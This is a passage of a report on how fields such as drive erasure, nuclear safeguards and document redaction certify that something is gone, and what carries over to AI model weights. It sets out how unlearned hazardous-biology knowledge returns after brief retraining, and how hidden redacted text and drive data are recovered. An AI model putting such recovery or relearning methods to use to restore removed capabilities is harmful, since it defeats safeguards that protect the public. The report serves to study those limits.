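# How other fields certify that something is gone, and what carries over to AI model weights

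## What a certificate of removal can claim

A certificate of removal is a signed statement, on which a third party may rely, that something specified is gone to a stated standard. A recycling firm signs one for a bank's old hard drives, and a statistician signs one for a hospital that wants to release patient records. Treaty inspectors sign something similar after watching a crew cut up a missile. The third party may be a regulator, a court, a buyer or another government. It usually did not witness the removal, and it has nothing left to inspect afterwards.

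A company might report that it has deleted an AI model, or that a model still on sale can no longer help anyone make a pathogen. A regulator who accepts such a report needs to know what it is based on. Other fields have worked on versions of this problem for decades, with mixed results. In all of them, a certificate can be true and still mislead, because "gone" has at least three meanings.

### One formula, three claims

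Suppose a company makes industrial glue from a secret formula, loses a lawsuit over it, and has to get rid of the formula.

A company could shred every paper copy of a formula and erase every file. This is *destroying copies*, which means making sure that no usable instance of an object or file remains anywhere. But the chemists still know the recipe and the plant still runs, so somebody could write the formula down again within days. The purchase ledger, which nobody thought of as a copy, also still lists how many tonnes of each ingredient the company buys, and anyone can calculate the proportions from that.

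The company could instead scrap the plant and disperse the staff. This is *eliminating capability*, which means making sure that an actor or system can no longer do something, whatever objects remain. If it works, the company can no longer make the glue. But the formula in the safe is still readable, and a rival with its own plant could buy it and start production.

Or it could publish the document with the quantities blacked out. This is *reducing information*, which means altering something that stays in use so that it no longer reveals a specified fact. Readers learn the glue's ingredients but not the amounts. The original is still in the safe, and the plant still makes glue.

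Capability is the hardest of the three to pin down, because part of it was never on paper. *Learning to build the bomb*, a Physics Today article on where weapons programmes find their workforce, uses Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie's distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can store and copy it. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can. In the glue plant, it might be the foreman's sense of when a batch has thickened enough. Shredding documents would not remove that knowledge, but dispersing the staff would slowly erode it, provided they stayed dispersed and got out of practice.

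Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, makes the same point about nuclear arsenals. Making disarmament hard to reverse means dismantling a network of materials, skills, meanings and institutions, and letting the tacit knowledge erode. Even then, people with enough money and time can rebuild what they had, which is called reconstitution. A capability certificate is therefore essentially an estimate of how long reconstitution would take a given group.

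### The parts of a certificate

A regulator needs every certificate to include the object covered, the level of effort assumed, the test applied, who signed it, and who is liable if it is wrong.

Data erasure comes closest to having a standard form for a certificate of removal. In *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) define sanitization as a process that makes access to data "infeasible for a given level of effort". The level of effort is the skill, money, time and access that the signer assumes an adversary will use to recover the data. Paper cut into strips is safe from a passer-by, but probably not from a competitor with a scanner and a month to work on it. If the signer doesn't state the level of effort, nobody can tell what evidence would prove the certificate wrong.

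The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, takes a similar approach. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) acknowledges that absolute assurance is not possible and aims for "credible" assurance. It can stop inspecting a batch of material that has become "practicably irrecoverable", even though recovery might still be possible at extreme cost.

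In the public draft of July 2025, Chandramouli and Hibbard want the certificate to identify a single device by manufacturer, model and serial number, and to list the method, the tool and its version. The scope is deliberately narrow, so the signer vouches for one drive and makes no statement about "our customer data". The certificate has no separate line for the level of effort, so a reader has to work it out from the method.

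The draft distinguishes verification, which establishes whether the technique ran to completion, from validation, which establishes whether the data is out of reach. A technique can pass verification and fail validation. For example, a degausser, which wipes magnetic disks with a strong field, can run without a fault on a solid-state drive and leave the data in place, because the drive does not store data magnetically.

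The last items on the list are the name, job title, contact details and signature of the person who did the checking. The list allows this person to work for the drive's owner, and it doesn't mention liability. Liability has to come from a contract, a licence or a statute, and without one of those, someone who signs falsely faces very little penalty.

The final version of the guidelines appeared in September 2025 with a revised sample form. According to *What is a Certificate of Destruction?*, a page by the erasure software vendor BitRaser, the new form adds a field for validation. It also omits the 2014 form's fields for whether the data had been backed up and where. A signer can now complete the form without mentioning that other copies exist.

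### Correctness and completeness

The backup problem is general, and arms inspectors have the best vocabulary for it. They start with a *declaration*, the owner's list of what exists, and check it for *correctness* (the listed items are as described) and *completeness* (the owner left nothing out).

Richard Hooper, who managed the IAEA's reform programme in the 1990s, wrote in an article for the agency (2003) that its accounting for declared material had proved reliable. Inspectors verified that a state's first report was correct, but tacitly assumed that it was complete. Then they discovered that Iraq had been running a clandestine weapons programme. According to a timeline by the U.S. Department of Energy (2021), the discovery came in 1991, and the agency's board reaffirmed in 1995 that inspections should verify both correctness and completeness. The IAEA (2013) now describes this as a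 right and an obligation. It wants assurance that nobody has diverted material from declared activities, and separately that there are no undeclared ones.

Checking that a declaration is correct is laborious but straightforward, because inspectors can count and weigh the listed items. To check that it is complete, they have to look for items that aren't listed, so they compare the declaration with any other evidence they can get, including old operating records, import figures, satellite pictures and dust samples, and investigate any inconsistencies. Hooper thought this required a high level of cooperation, sometimes including access to people and places that the state has no legal duty to provide. North Korea cooperated well at first, then less and less as problems surfaced. In 2003 the agency still could not determine whether the country's first report had been complete.

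Hooper also describes about 120 states that had, or were about to have, a simplified arrangement because they had declared next to no nuclear material. For these states, Hooper notes, correctness and completeness are the same thing. An empty list is correct only if it is complete. "We have no copies left" is the same kind of declaration, so an inspector cannot start with the easier task of checking the items on the list.

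Part of the remedy is *chain of custody*. NIST's *Chain of Custody* entry, whose definition comes from the handling of evidence, describes it as a record of each person who handled an item, when it changed hands and why. For disposal, the record has to run unbroken from identification to destruction, with seals or serial numbers to show that the item destroyed is the one listed. Chandramouli and Hibbard want entries for when a device arrives in the organisation, when it leaves its place of last use and when it reaches the place of sanitization. If the earlier entries are missing, an auditor can establish only that the organisation sanitized certain drives, not whether it sanitized all of them. Even an unbroken record can't account for a drive that was never listed.

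### Two ways to be wrong

A wrong test result can lead a regulator to release something that is still contaminated or hold back something that is clean. These mistakes usually harm different people, such as the neighbours of a contaminated site that is opened and the owner of a clean site that is kept closed.

Statisticians call these type I and type II errors, and which is which depends on the starting presumption. In the IAEA glossary, the presumption is that no material is missing. A type I error is then a false alarm, and the agency keeps its probability very small, for example 1%. A type II error is a missed diversion, with probability β. A regulator who presumes that a site is dirty until shown otherwise reverses the labels, so describing the errors in words is safer.

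With a fixed amount of measurement, pushing one error down pushes the other up. Measuring more helps with both, and the glossary has a formula for how many items inspectors should check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

Here N is the number of items in the store, and D is the smallest number of items a thief would have to empty to get the amount that inspectors worry about. Take 200 containers of 2 kilograms each, and suppose that the inspectors want to catch the loss of 8 kilograms. The thief has to empty at least four containers, so D is 4. To keep the chance of missing the theft to 10%, the inspectors have to check 88 containers. For 5% they need 106, and for 1% they need 137. (This assumes that their instruments make no mistakes.)

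The formula is reliable only if N is accurate, and N comes from the owner's declaration. Inspectors could open all 200 declared containers and still learn nothing about a 201st stored elsewhere. Sampling measures the declaration's correctness, but it is easy to mistake the result for a measure of completeness.

### Model weights, unlearning and relearning

A language model is stored as a large file of numbers called *weights*, often many billions of them. To produce text, a computer turns the words so far into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of arithmetic, and gets a probability for each possible next word. The weights start out more or less random, and a training program repeatedly adjusts all of them slightly to make the real next word in a huge body of text more probable. Engineers don't put individual facts in particular places in the file.

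All three claims from the glue company apply here. The weights are a file, so people can copy it and try to destroy the copies. A developer can also claim that a model has lost a capability, or that it no longer reveals a particular fact, such as a person's address. For these last two claims, weights differ from ordinary data. A clerk can delete a customer from a database by finding the row and removing it, but a model has no such row. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) draws the same contrast, because the aim with a model is to return its outputs to what they would have been had it never learned the data.

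Researchers have tried to find where a model stores a given fact. One method, causal tracing, scrambles a model's input and then restores its internal signals piece by piece to see which piece brings the right answer back. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether the locations found this way help with changing a fact. They could change it by editing weights elsewhere, and the tracing results didn't help them choose the best layer to edit. One variant of the task did show some relation between tracing results and editing success, but the choice of layer predicted success far better. More recently, *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found that the same fact depends on different weights under different tasks. An engineer who disables the weights used in one task may therefore leave the fact accessible through others.

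*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it no longer has specified knowledge or abilities. Researchers use the word for two different results, an ambiguity that *Position* (2026) criticizes. In the older sense, there is a definite set of training data to forget, and the unlearning is better the closer the altered model comes to one retrained from scratch on the rest of the data. In the looser sense, the model only stops giving certain answers under certain prompts. A certificate with only the word "unlearned" on it could mean either.

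Developers could retrain the model without the documents, which *The Unseen Threat* (2026) counts as exact unlearning, but this usually costs too much to repeat for every request. A crude alternative is to add random noise to all the weights. Adding more noise makes the model depend less on everything it learned, including what the developer wanted to keep. Even exact retraining would not show that a capability is gone, because a model that never saw the removed documents might work out the same information from other documents.

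*Relearning* is the return of removed knowledge after a small amount of further training. It is roughly equivalent to the reconstitution of a weapons programme, but much faster. In one test in *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), a model's score on questions about hazardous biology was 64.8% before unlearning and 38.9% after, then rose to 61.0% within 25 training steps. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) says bluntly of such cases: "A secret that returns in one gradient step was not removed". The survey *SoK* (2026) finds no formal guarantee that unlearning is genuine. It also warns that tests on the unmodified weights can miss knowledge that a slight change to them would bring back. A certificate's claim therefore depends on the level of effort it assumes, specifically whether the adversary can only type questions or can also train the model.

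### The cases

This report reviews ten precedents before returning to model weights. In one, firms that erase storage media claim to destroy copies, one device at a time. Three others concern reducing the information in documents or records: redacted documents whose hidden text people recovered, health records that an expert certifies as anonymous, and attacks that put names back on such records.

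Former nuclear sites and polluted land fit the scheme less neatly, because cleaning them up doesn't involve removing a skill or hiding a fact. The closest claim is that copies have been destroyed, since the surveyor has to show that no patch above the limit remains anywhere on the site.

The treaties on missiles and bombers also concern destroying copies, if a missile counts as a copy. So does the dismantling of nuclear warheads, where the inspector may not see the warhead's design. Chemical disarmament covers both stockpiles and the plants that made them, so it concerns capability as well as copies. It also requires a declaration, and Syria's is the standard example of an incomplete one. South Africa, Iraq and Libya are the cases about capability itself. The report then covers two claims about AI models, first that every copy of a model is gone, and then that a model still in use has lost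 a capability.

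## Erasing storage media and issuing certificates of destruction

When someone deletes a file, the computer usually leaves its contents on the drive. A drive stores data in numbered blocks, often of 4,096 bytes each, and the operating system keeps an index of which blocks belong to which file. Deleting a file removes its entry from the index and marks its blocks as free. The old contents stay there until the system reuses those blocks, which may happen within a minute or not at all. A quick reformat does much the same to the whole drive. Recovery programs, many of them free, ignore the index and read the blocks directly.

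A company that retires a thousand drives has to do more than delete files, and anyone who relies on its certificate needs to know how much more it did. In the United States, the usual reference is NIST's guidelines on media sanitization, which Chandramouli and Hibbard revised in September 2025. NIST's glossary entry for *sanitization* still lists older definitions that require recovery to be impossible. The guidelines' three methods, Clear, Purge and Destroy, make sense only under the newer definition, which depends on how much effort someone puts into recovering the data.

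### Clear, Purge and Destroy

Clear protects against someone who plugs the drive into an ordinary computer and runs recovery software. The usual technique is to overwrite every block the user can address. Some phones and office machines don't let their owners overwrite anything. For these, a factory reset counts as Clear even if it only deletes the pointers to the files, as long as users can't get the files back through the device's own interface.

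Purging protects data against recovery in a state-of-the-art laboratory, and it may leave the drive reusable. In the July 2025 draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard give a nation state as an example of an adversary with such a laboratory. Purging usually means sending the drive a command that makes its controller erase everything, including areas that ordinary write commands can't reach.

Destroy protects against laboratory recovery to the same standard as Purge, which is stricter than Clear. Its techniques, which include melting, burning and shredding, also leave the drive unusable. The practical advantage of Destroy is that it works on a broken drive that no longer accepts commands.

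Physical destruction can also leave data behind. Bending a drive or shooting a hole through it may leave parts that a laboratory can read. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against shredding and pulverizing for anything but the least sensitive data, because data is now stored so densely. A modern hard disk holds roughly a terabit per square inch, so a fragment two millimetres across can hold several hundred megabytes. Reading that fragment would be very hard, but physical destruction is supposed to prevent recovery even in a laboratory.

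For years, careful owners overwrote their drives with different patterns, in up to 39 passes. The draft advises against this because one overwrite typically hinders recovery even in a laboratory, and extra passes add very little. The bigger problem is that overwriting never reaches some blocks, even with more passes.

Solid-state drives have many such blocks. Their flash memory wears out with use, and the controller has to erase it before writing to it again. When a user overwrites a file, the controller therefore generally writes the new version to a fresh location, updates its map and leaves the old version to erase later. It also keeps spare capacity that the user can't address. The draft gives the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical storage, of which the user can reach 900 GB. User data can be anywhere in the 1,024 GB, so an owner who overwrites every visible block may leave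 up to 124 GB untouched.

The choice of method depends on how sensitive the data is and where the drive is going. Connolly's *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, a guide published by the erasure vendor Blancco, quotes the final NIST text as favouring Purge over Clear whenever possible. For highly sensitive data on drives that leave the organisation, the advice is to destroy the drives.

### What the 2025 revision changed

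The 2014 edition had tables showing technicians what to do with each kind of device, but the tables became outdated. *Storage Sanitization* (Hibbard, 2022) listed that edition as obsolete three years before its replacement came out.

Chandramouli and Hibbard took the tables out. They cover cryptographic erase themselves, but for other techniques they refer readers to IEEE 2883, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, to the specifications of the US National Security Agency, or to any standard that the organisation has approved. According to *IEEE 2883 Standard* (Hatfield, 2022), IEEE 2883 specifies techniques for each type of medium and each type of interface. It also has conformance requirements, so a manufacturer's claim to meet it can be true or false.

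The NIST document is now mostly about running a sanitization programme. An organisation should have trained staff, calibrated equipment, records, and a policy that matches each class of data to a minimum method. This focus makes sense because organisations often lose data through drives that nobody erased, but it also makes a certificate harder to interpret. "Purged to NIST 800-88" used to point to a table with instructions for that device. Now the reader also needs to know which technique the technician used and which edition of which other standard it came from. That other standard is changing too. *The Storage Security Shake-Up* (Chandramouli, Suhler and colleagues, 2026) lists a revision of IEEE 2883 in progress, a new standard for Purge and Destruct (IEEE's name for Destroy), and a separate guide for cloud storage.

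The revision also separates verification, which establishes that the operation ran, from validation, which establishes that the data is inaccessible. Validation is mainly a judgement. Somebody reviews the error reports, considers whether the technique suited the device and whether the operator was qualified, and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. In the draft's example of a failed validation, a shredder runs without a fault but leaves pieces of an optical disc 50% larger than the organisation allows.

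After Clear or Purge, elaborate sampling of a drive's contents is unnecessary unless the organisation requires it, according to BitRaser's summary of the final text. This change was deliberate, according to the draft's change log. The draft had dropped almost all of the older language on verification.

The final text also downgrades degaussing. According to Connolly, it states that degaussing "does not currently constitute a destroy sanitization technique". Newer magnetic disks need a stronger field to wipe, so an older degausser may leave a drive that no longer works and looks safe but still holds its data. Chandramouli and Hibbard, who helped write the guidelines, were among the presenters of a January 2026 webinar whose slides still listed the classification of degaussing as an open question.

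### Cryptographic erase, step by step

Overwriting a large drive takes hours, and a customer of a cloud service can't overwrite it at all, because the provider controls the physical drives. Cryptographic erase avoids both problems. It makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying every copy of the key. In a self-encrypting drive it works like this:

1. The drive generates a random number, the media encryption key, before anyone stores data on it.
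2. The controller encrypts everything it writes with that key and decrypts everything it reads. The user can't turn this off.
3. The drive often encrypts the key itself with a second key, called a wrapping key, which it may derive from the user's password.
4. On command, the drive destroys the media encryption key or the wrapping key, by overwriting it with zeros, ones or random data.
5. The encrypted data stays where it was, but without the key it looks like noise.

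Cryptographic erasure can take a fraction of a second. The effort needed to recover the data is also easier to state than for any other method, because an adversary must either break the cipher or guess the key, whichever is easier. According to BitRaser, the final text requires at least 128 bits of security. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so an adversary testing a trillion per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

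That number is only as good as the assumptions behind it, though, and there are quite a few.

Cryptographic erase requires the drive to have encrypted all the data from the first write. If the owner switched encryption on after a year of use, the first year's data may remain unencrypted in blocks that the controller has since retired. The draft rules out cryptographic erase in this case, and also when nobody knows whether the drive stored data before encryption was switched on. Some drives leave certain areas unencrypted on purpose. In the draft's model statement for manufacturers, the fictional "Acme" drive doesn't encrypt its device logs and keeps them after the erase.

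The key must be truly random. A faulty generator might produce only four billion different keys, and a laptop can try them all quickly, however long each key is.

The cipher and the way the drive applies it must stay sound for as long as the data matters. Connolly reports that the final text advises caution with data that will stay sensitive for a long time, since quantum computers or other advances could make the method insufficient. A more immediate concern is XTS-AES, the encryption that most self-encrypting drives use. Chandramouli and colleagues warn that encrypting a very large amount of data under one key makes the key easier to find. The 2025 edition of the relevant IEEE standard limits each key to 256 tebibytes of data and recommends no more than 1 tebibyte. Chandramouli and colleagues expect that most self-encrypting drives may have to change.

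Every copy of the key must be gone. A company may have backed the key up, or placed it in escrow with a third party in case an employee forgot the password. Copies can also survive inside the drive. When a user first sets a password, the drive encrypts a key it had stored unencrypted, and it has to erase the earlier version. In NIST's glossary entry for *CE*, the 2025 definition covers any key that protects the data's confidentiality, while an older one covers only the media encryption key. The broader definition makes the method practical for a cloud customer who holds the key elsewhere, but it also means there are more places to look for copies.

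Finally, the command must do what the manufacturer says it does. One of the ten questions the draft suggests asking the manufacturer is what happens if the drive can't erase the location where it stored the key. In the model answer, the drive tries to rewrite that location, continues, and reports success if everything else went well. Read literally, this answer would let a drive report success with a copy of the key still in a defective block.

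None of these assumptions is unreasonable, and cryptographic erase is probably the best method for a well-made drive with a known history. But the technician who runs the command can check hardly any of the assumptions, because they concern what the manufacturer built, what the first administrator switched on, and what someone in another department backed up.

### What a sample of blocks can show

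An obvious way to check an erased drive is to read some blocks at random and see whether they are empty. Suppose that a fraction f of the blocks still hold old data and that the checker reads n blocks. The chance of missing all of the old data is then:

(1 − f)ⁿ

If 0.1% of the blocks still hold data and the checker reads 3,000 blocks at random, the chance of missing all the surviving data is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 3,000 clean reads are decent evidence that less than 0.1% of the blocks still hold data. A hard disk can do perhaps a hundred random reads per second, so the test takes about half a minute. It would catch the most common failure, where nobody erased the drive at all.

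But 0.1% of a 1 TB drive is a gigabyte, which is room for a large customer database. Now suppose that only one block survives. A 1 TB drive has about 244 million blocks of 4,096 bytes, and 3,000 reads will find the surviving one with a probability of 3,000 in 244 million, or about 1 in 81,000. One block can hold 256 sixteen-digit card numbers or a great many encryption keys. (The IAEA's formula for containers gives the same results, with D set to about 244,000 blocks in the first case and to 1 in the second.)

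Ruling out smaller remnants takes many more reads. To show with the same confidence that less than a megabyte survives, the checker needs about three million clean reads. At a hundred per second, this takes over eight hours, longer than reading the entire drive from beginning to end. To have a 95% chance of finding a single surviving block, the checker has to read 95% of the drive.

The calculation also assumes that every block is equally likely to be selected. But the checker can read only the blocks that the controller exposes, so blocks in the spare capacity are never sampled. Those are the blocks most likely to have escaped erasure, so the sample is biased towards a clean result. Sampling is even weaker after a cryptographic erase. The checker sees noise, as expected, but can't tell from it whether a copy of the key exists elsewhere.

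Dropping the sampling requirement therefore did less harm than it might seem. Sampling is a good way to catch a drive that somebody forgot to erase, and organisations can still use it for that, but it could never show that a drive was empty. But without sampling, the certificate depends almost entirely on the drive's own report, and Chandramouli and Hibbard concede in the draft that users may find it "difficult or impossible" to know how a drive carries out the command.

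### Tests on real drives

The best-known study of how people erase drives in practice is still Simson Garfinkel and Abhi Shelat's *Remembrance of Data Passed* (2003). They bought 158 used hard drives between 2000 and 2002, mostly from online auctions and small dealers, and could read 129 of them. Only 12 of those, or 9%, had been completely overwritten. On the others they found more than 5,000 credit card numbers, along with medical and financial records. One drive seemed to come from a cash machine in Illinois and held a year of its transactions. None of this required a laboratory. Many of the previous owners had tried to erase their drives, typically by deleting files or reformatting, and presumably thought it had worked.

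Michael Wei and colleagues (2011), in *Reliably Erasing Data from Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, tested whether erasure works when the owner does it properly. They filled solid-state drives with recognizable patterns, erased them by various methods, then took the drives apart and read the memory chips without going through the controller. This attack defeats Clear and is fairly cheap. Their equipment cost about $1,000, and they estimated that a simpler version would cost $200.

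The researchers first tested the built-in erase command. Eight of 12 drives reported supporting it. One of the eight encrypted its contents, so the researchers couldn't tell from the chips whether the erase had worked. Of the other seven, only four carried out the command reliably. One drive reported success but had erased nothing, and a computer could still open its file system, so a technician who relied on that report could have signed a false certificate in good faith.

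Overwriting the whole visible drive twice was usually enough to erase the data, but on one drive about 1% of it, roughly a gigabyte, remained after twenty passes. Overwriting a single file failed on every solid-state drive, leaving between 4% and 75% of the file's contents on the chips.

These drives are now more than fifteen years old, and the standards for erase commands have since improved, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to a drive bought today. But the same controller still performs the erase and reports on it, and an outsider can check the report only by taking the drive apart.

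In *Self-Encrypting Deception*, Carlo Meijer and Bernard van Gastel (2019) examined the encryption built into solid-state drives. They reverse-engineered the internal software of drives from three manufacturers, made between 2014 and 2018, and found that on many models they could recover all the data without the password. On some Crucial models, the encryption key did not depend on the password. The drive only checked whether the password was correct before unlocking the key, so the researchers altered the software to accept any password. The Samsung 840 EVO stored its key in memory that it managed in the same way as ordinary data. When the owner set a password, the drive wrote a protected version of the key to a new location, and the old unprotected version could remain.

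Meijer and van Gastel tested whether a thief could read data on the drives, not whether cryptographic erase worked. The Crucial flaw might not matter after an erase, provided the drive destroyed the key. The Samsung flaw matters a great deal, because a drive that can't reliably overwrite an old copy of its key can't reliably perform a cryptographic erase. Both manufacturers advertised strong encryption, so a buyer who asked about the cipher would have been reassured.

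More recent evidence on resale comes mostly from companies that sell data erasure. In 2019 Blancco and the data recovery firm Ontrack bought 159 used drives on eBay in the United States, Britain, Germany and Finland. They found sensitive data on 42% of them, and data that identified people on more than 15%. According to Blancco, every seller had given an assurance that the drives were properly wiped. The 42% figure doesn't show that things have improved since 2003, when 91% of drives failed, because Garfinkel and Shelat counted every drive that nobody had fully overwritten, whether or not it held anything sensitive. Connolly reports that in Blancco's 2026 survey, over 30% of enterprises had suffered a data leak in the previous year, and a third of those leaks came from redeployed drives or devices that still held data. Blancco has an obvious interest in such numbers, but the eBay study was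 at least based on examining actual drives, and it suggests that sellers' assurances are unreliable.

### What the certificate proves

Suppose a hospital receives a completed certificate for one drive, with Purge as the method and cryptographic erase as the technique. What can the hospital conclude?

If the signer of the certificate is honest, someone sent an erase command to the drive and the drive reported success. This rules out the possibility that the drive was sold without any attempt to erase it, and the certificate gives investigators a name and a date. But the hospital can't conclude that the drive's software works or that no backup of the encryption key exists, because the signer probably doesn't know.

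Many certificates contain less detail. Destruction firms sometimes issue one certificate for a whole load, recording only the number of items or their weight. Nobody can use a certificate that reads "212 hard drives, shredded" to check whether a particular drive was in the load. Even the draft by Chandramouli and Hibbard lets organisations skip the certificate for large numbers of drives with data of very low sensitivity. This is a sensible way to save money, but an auditor then has to take the organisation's word for how sensitive the data was.

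Customers who can't check the drives can check the destruction firm instead, or pay someone else to. The best-known accreditation for these firms is NAID AAA, run by the trade association i-SIGMA. Its auditors make scheduled and surprise visits to check things such as staff screening, site security and destruction equipment. Electronics recyclers have a separate scheme called R2, which is unrelated to Revision 2 of the NIST guidelines. The *R2 Guidance & Knowledge Base* from SERI, the organisation behind the scheme, requires recyclers to follow a defined process that demonstrates "100% effectiveness" of destruction, and to keep assessing the quality of their data sanitization. For the method, it refers them to Appendix A of the 2014 NIST guidelines, an appendix that Chandramouli and Hibbard deleted in 2025.

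Erasure products can also be certified. The testing body ADISA, for example, has certified Blancco's software for both the new NIST guidelines and IEEE 2883.

Accreditation makes fraud riskier and sloppiness less likely, particularly when auditors arrive unannounced. But an auditor learns how a plant operates and doesn't see what happens to a drive that arrives after the visit. Requiring "100% effectiveness" is also strange because, as the sampling arithmetic shows, nobody can test the process to that standard. In practice, the requirement has to mean that the recycler found no failures among the drives it checked.

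The standards bodies know this is a weak point. The International Data Sanitization Consortium, an industry group, described a draft of the storage security standard ISO/IEC 27040 as adding firm requirements on what counts as proof of sanitization. Suhler (2023), in *IEEE Security in Storage Working Group*, raised the possibility of an IEEE certification for "proof of eradication". But Chandramouli and colleagues still listed what counts as proof of sanitization as an open question in the January 2026 slides, two years after the ISO standard came out.

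It would help if a drive could prove to an outsider what it had done, without the outsider having to trust the controller. Researchers have worked on such proofs for a device's memory, and the section on destroying every copy of a model discusses them.

### Morgan Stanley

In 2016 the bank Morgan Stanley closed two data centres that served its wealth management business. It hired a moving and storage company to dispose of thousands of drives and servers, many of which held customer data. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which published its findings in September 2022, the company had no experience or expertise in destroying data. The movers sold thousands of the devices to a third party, and some ended up on an internet auction site with customers' data still on them.

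Morgan Stanley found out in October 2017, when an IT consultant in Oklahoma who had bought some of its drives online emailed to say the data was readable. The bank got some devices back, which held thousands of pieces of unencrypted customer data. It never recovered the vast majority of the devices.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined two Morgan Stanley banks $60 million in October 2020. It found that the banks had failed to assess the risks of using vendors and subcontractors, monitor the vendor properly, or keep an adequate inventory of the customer data on the devices. The SEC also fined Morgan Stanley's wealth management firm $35 million for failures that affected about 15 million customers. The firm settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

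An adversary in this case needed only an auction account, not a laboratory. The choice between Clear, Purge and Destroy made no difference, because the drives left the bank's chain of custody before anyone applied any of them. Certificates might have helped, but only if someone at the bank had compared their serial numbers with a complete list of what had left the building.

The regulators also fined the bank that owned the data, not the company that sold the drives. A bank in this position may be able to recover money from its vendor under their contract, but it remains responsible to its customers after handing over the hardware.

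The SEC described a second failure, in which the firm replaced servers at local offices and branches and then couldn't account for 42 of them. The servers came with encryption that would have limited the damage, but the firm hadn't switched it on for years. In a 2020 letter to customers, Morgan Stanley described the missing servers' disks as encrypted, but added that the manufacturer had since reported a software flaw. The flaw could have left small amounts of deleted data on the disks in unencrypted form, which destroying the encryption keys would not have made unreadable.

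## Redacted documents whose hidden text was recovered

Redacting a document is harder to get right than erasing a drive, because redaction has to remove only a name or a paragraph and keep the rest. Often the only evidence that the secret part is gone is that it isn't visible on the page.

On paper, the absence of visible text was decent evidence that it was gone, because a clerk had cut the words out, or inked over them and photocopied the result. But an electronic document contains much more data than it displays.

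### How a PDF stores a page

A PDF stores a page as a list of drawing instructions, such as printing text at a given position, drawing a filled rectangle, or placing an image. The viewing program carries them out in order, so a black rectangle drawn after a line of text covers it on the screen. The text is still in the file, and anyone can recover it by selecting that area and copying it.

A scanned page is an image. To make it searchable, software recognizes the letters and adds them to the page as invisible text. Someone who then blacks out a name in the image may leave the same name in the invisible text.

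The file can also contain earlier versions of the document, because many programs save an edit by adding it to the end of the file and leaving the earlier version in place. Metadata, such as the author's name and the software used, is stored in another part of the file.

A redaction can fail in three ways. The words may still be under the box. They may be gone, but the gap they left and the text around it may reveal what they were. Or a copy may survive somewhere nobody checked, such as an earlier revision or a hidden spreadsheet tab.

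### Words left under the box

On 8 January 2019, lawyers for Paul Manafort, who had chaired Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, filed a reply to prosecutors who accused Manafort of lying to them. Black bars covered several passages. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Thank you to everyone who can't redact documents properly* (2019), the Guardian reporter Jon Swaine copied the text under the bars and pasted it into a new document. The lawyers had published accusations against their client that the prosecutors had kept secret. Fleishman (2019), in *Manafort Lawyers Accidentally Reveal Trump's Campaign Chair Shared Polling Data*, reported that these included the accusation that Manafort had shared polling data with an alleged Russian intelligence officer.

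Many other lawyers have made the same mistake. Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2023), in *Story Beyond the Eye*, searched RECAP, a public archive of about ten million US federal court documents, for black boxes with text still underneath. They found them in 710 documents. The boxes covered 6,541 names and about 140,000 words in all, often whole paragraphs at a time. The researchers gave the list to the courts, which notified the people affected.

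Some redactions fail because the software is faulty. Bland and colleagues tested 11 popular redaction tools they found through Google. Two of them, PDFzorro and PDFescape Online, drew a box over the selected words but left the words in the file, so users had good reason to think the text was gone. Both developers have since fixed the fault.

In the best-known recent case, the US Justice Department released thousands of files about the late sex offender Jeffrey Epstein on 19 December 2025, as a new law required. Within days, people on social media and in the press were reporting that anyone could recover the redacted text by copying and pasting. *A case study in PDF forensics* (Wyatt, 2025), an analysis for the PDF Association, examined a random sample of the 4,085 PDFs and found no text that could be recovered this way. The department had turned the pages into images and blacked out the pixels.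 The text that people had recovered came from older court exhibits on the department's website, including one from a lawsuit against JPMorgan Chase. In those exhibits, boxes covered the text without removing it from the file.

Wyatt acknowledges that files outside the sample may be worse. An anonymous project's *Defective Redactions in DOJ Court Filing Archive* counts about 12,000 court filings with faulty redactions, and reports that the Justice Department had replaced them with image versions by 25 February 2026. The count looks too high, because the project examined 12,220 filings and it is unlikely that nearly all of them had a bad redaction.

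The error in a larger release of about three million files in January 2026 was simpler. Reviewers left some names unredacted, including those of FBI staff and Epstein's victims, which was a failure of completeness in the inspectors' terms. Emails described in Raw Story's *FBI security scare as it reveals own staff 'inadvertently' named in Epstein Files* (2026) show that the FBI had processed 594,365 files in one 15-day stretch.

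### Working out a word from the gap

Most of the tools that Bland and colleagues tested removed the words but left a gap of exactly the same width, so that the rest of the line would stay where it was. In most typefaces, the width of the gap is a strong clue to which words were removed.

In Times New Roman, an "m" is nearly three times as wide as an "i". In 12-point type, the lower-case words "martian", "templar" and "mineral" are all the same width, about 13 millimetres, while "cat" is only 5 millimetres wide. A 13-millimetre gap therefore rules out "cat" but not the other three. The gap can be measured from the PDF itself, which records positions in units of about four thousandths of a millimetre.

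Microsoft Word adds a second clue. The letter widths it uses internally differ slightly from those in the font. When Word saves a PDF, it adds up these differences from left to right along each line. Once the total passes 0.3% of the font size, about a hundredth of a millimetre in 12-point type, Word shifts a letter to compensate and starts counting again. The position of each shift therefore depends on all the letters since the previous one. If someone redacts a name after Word has saved the PDF, the letters to the right of the name keep the shifts that Word calculated with the name in place. A program can detect these shifts, although they are too small for a reader to see.

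Bland and colleagues needed several months to work out Word's rules, but after that the attack took little computation. Their program takes a list of candidate names, lays out the line with each one in the gap, and discards every name that doesn't reproduce the released file exactly. An old laptop could test 80,000 names a second, so a list of 151,671 American surnames takes about two seconds.

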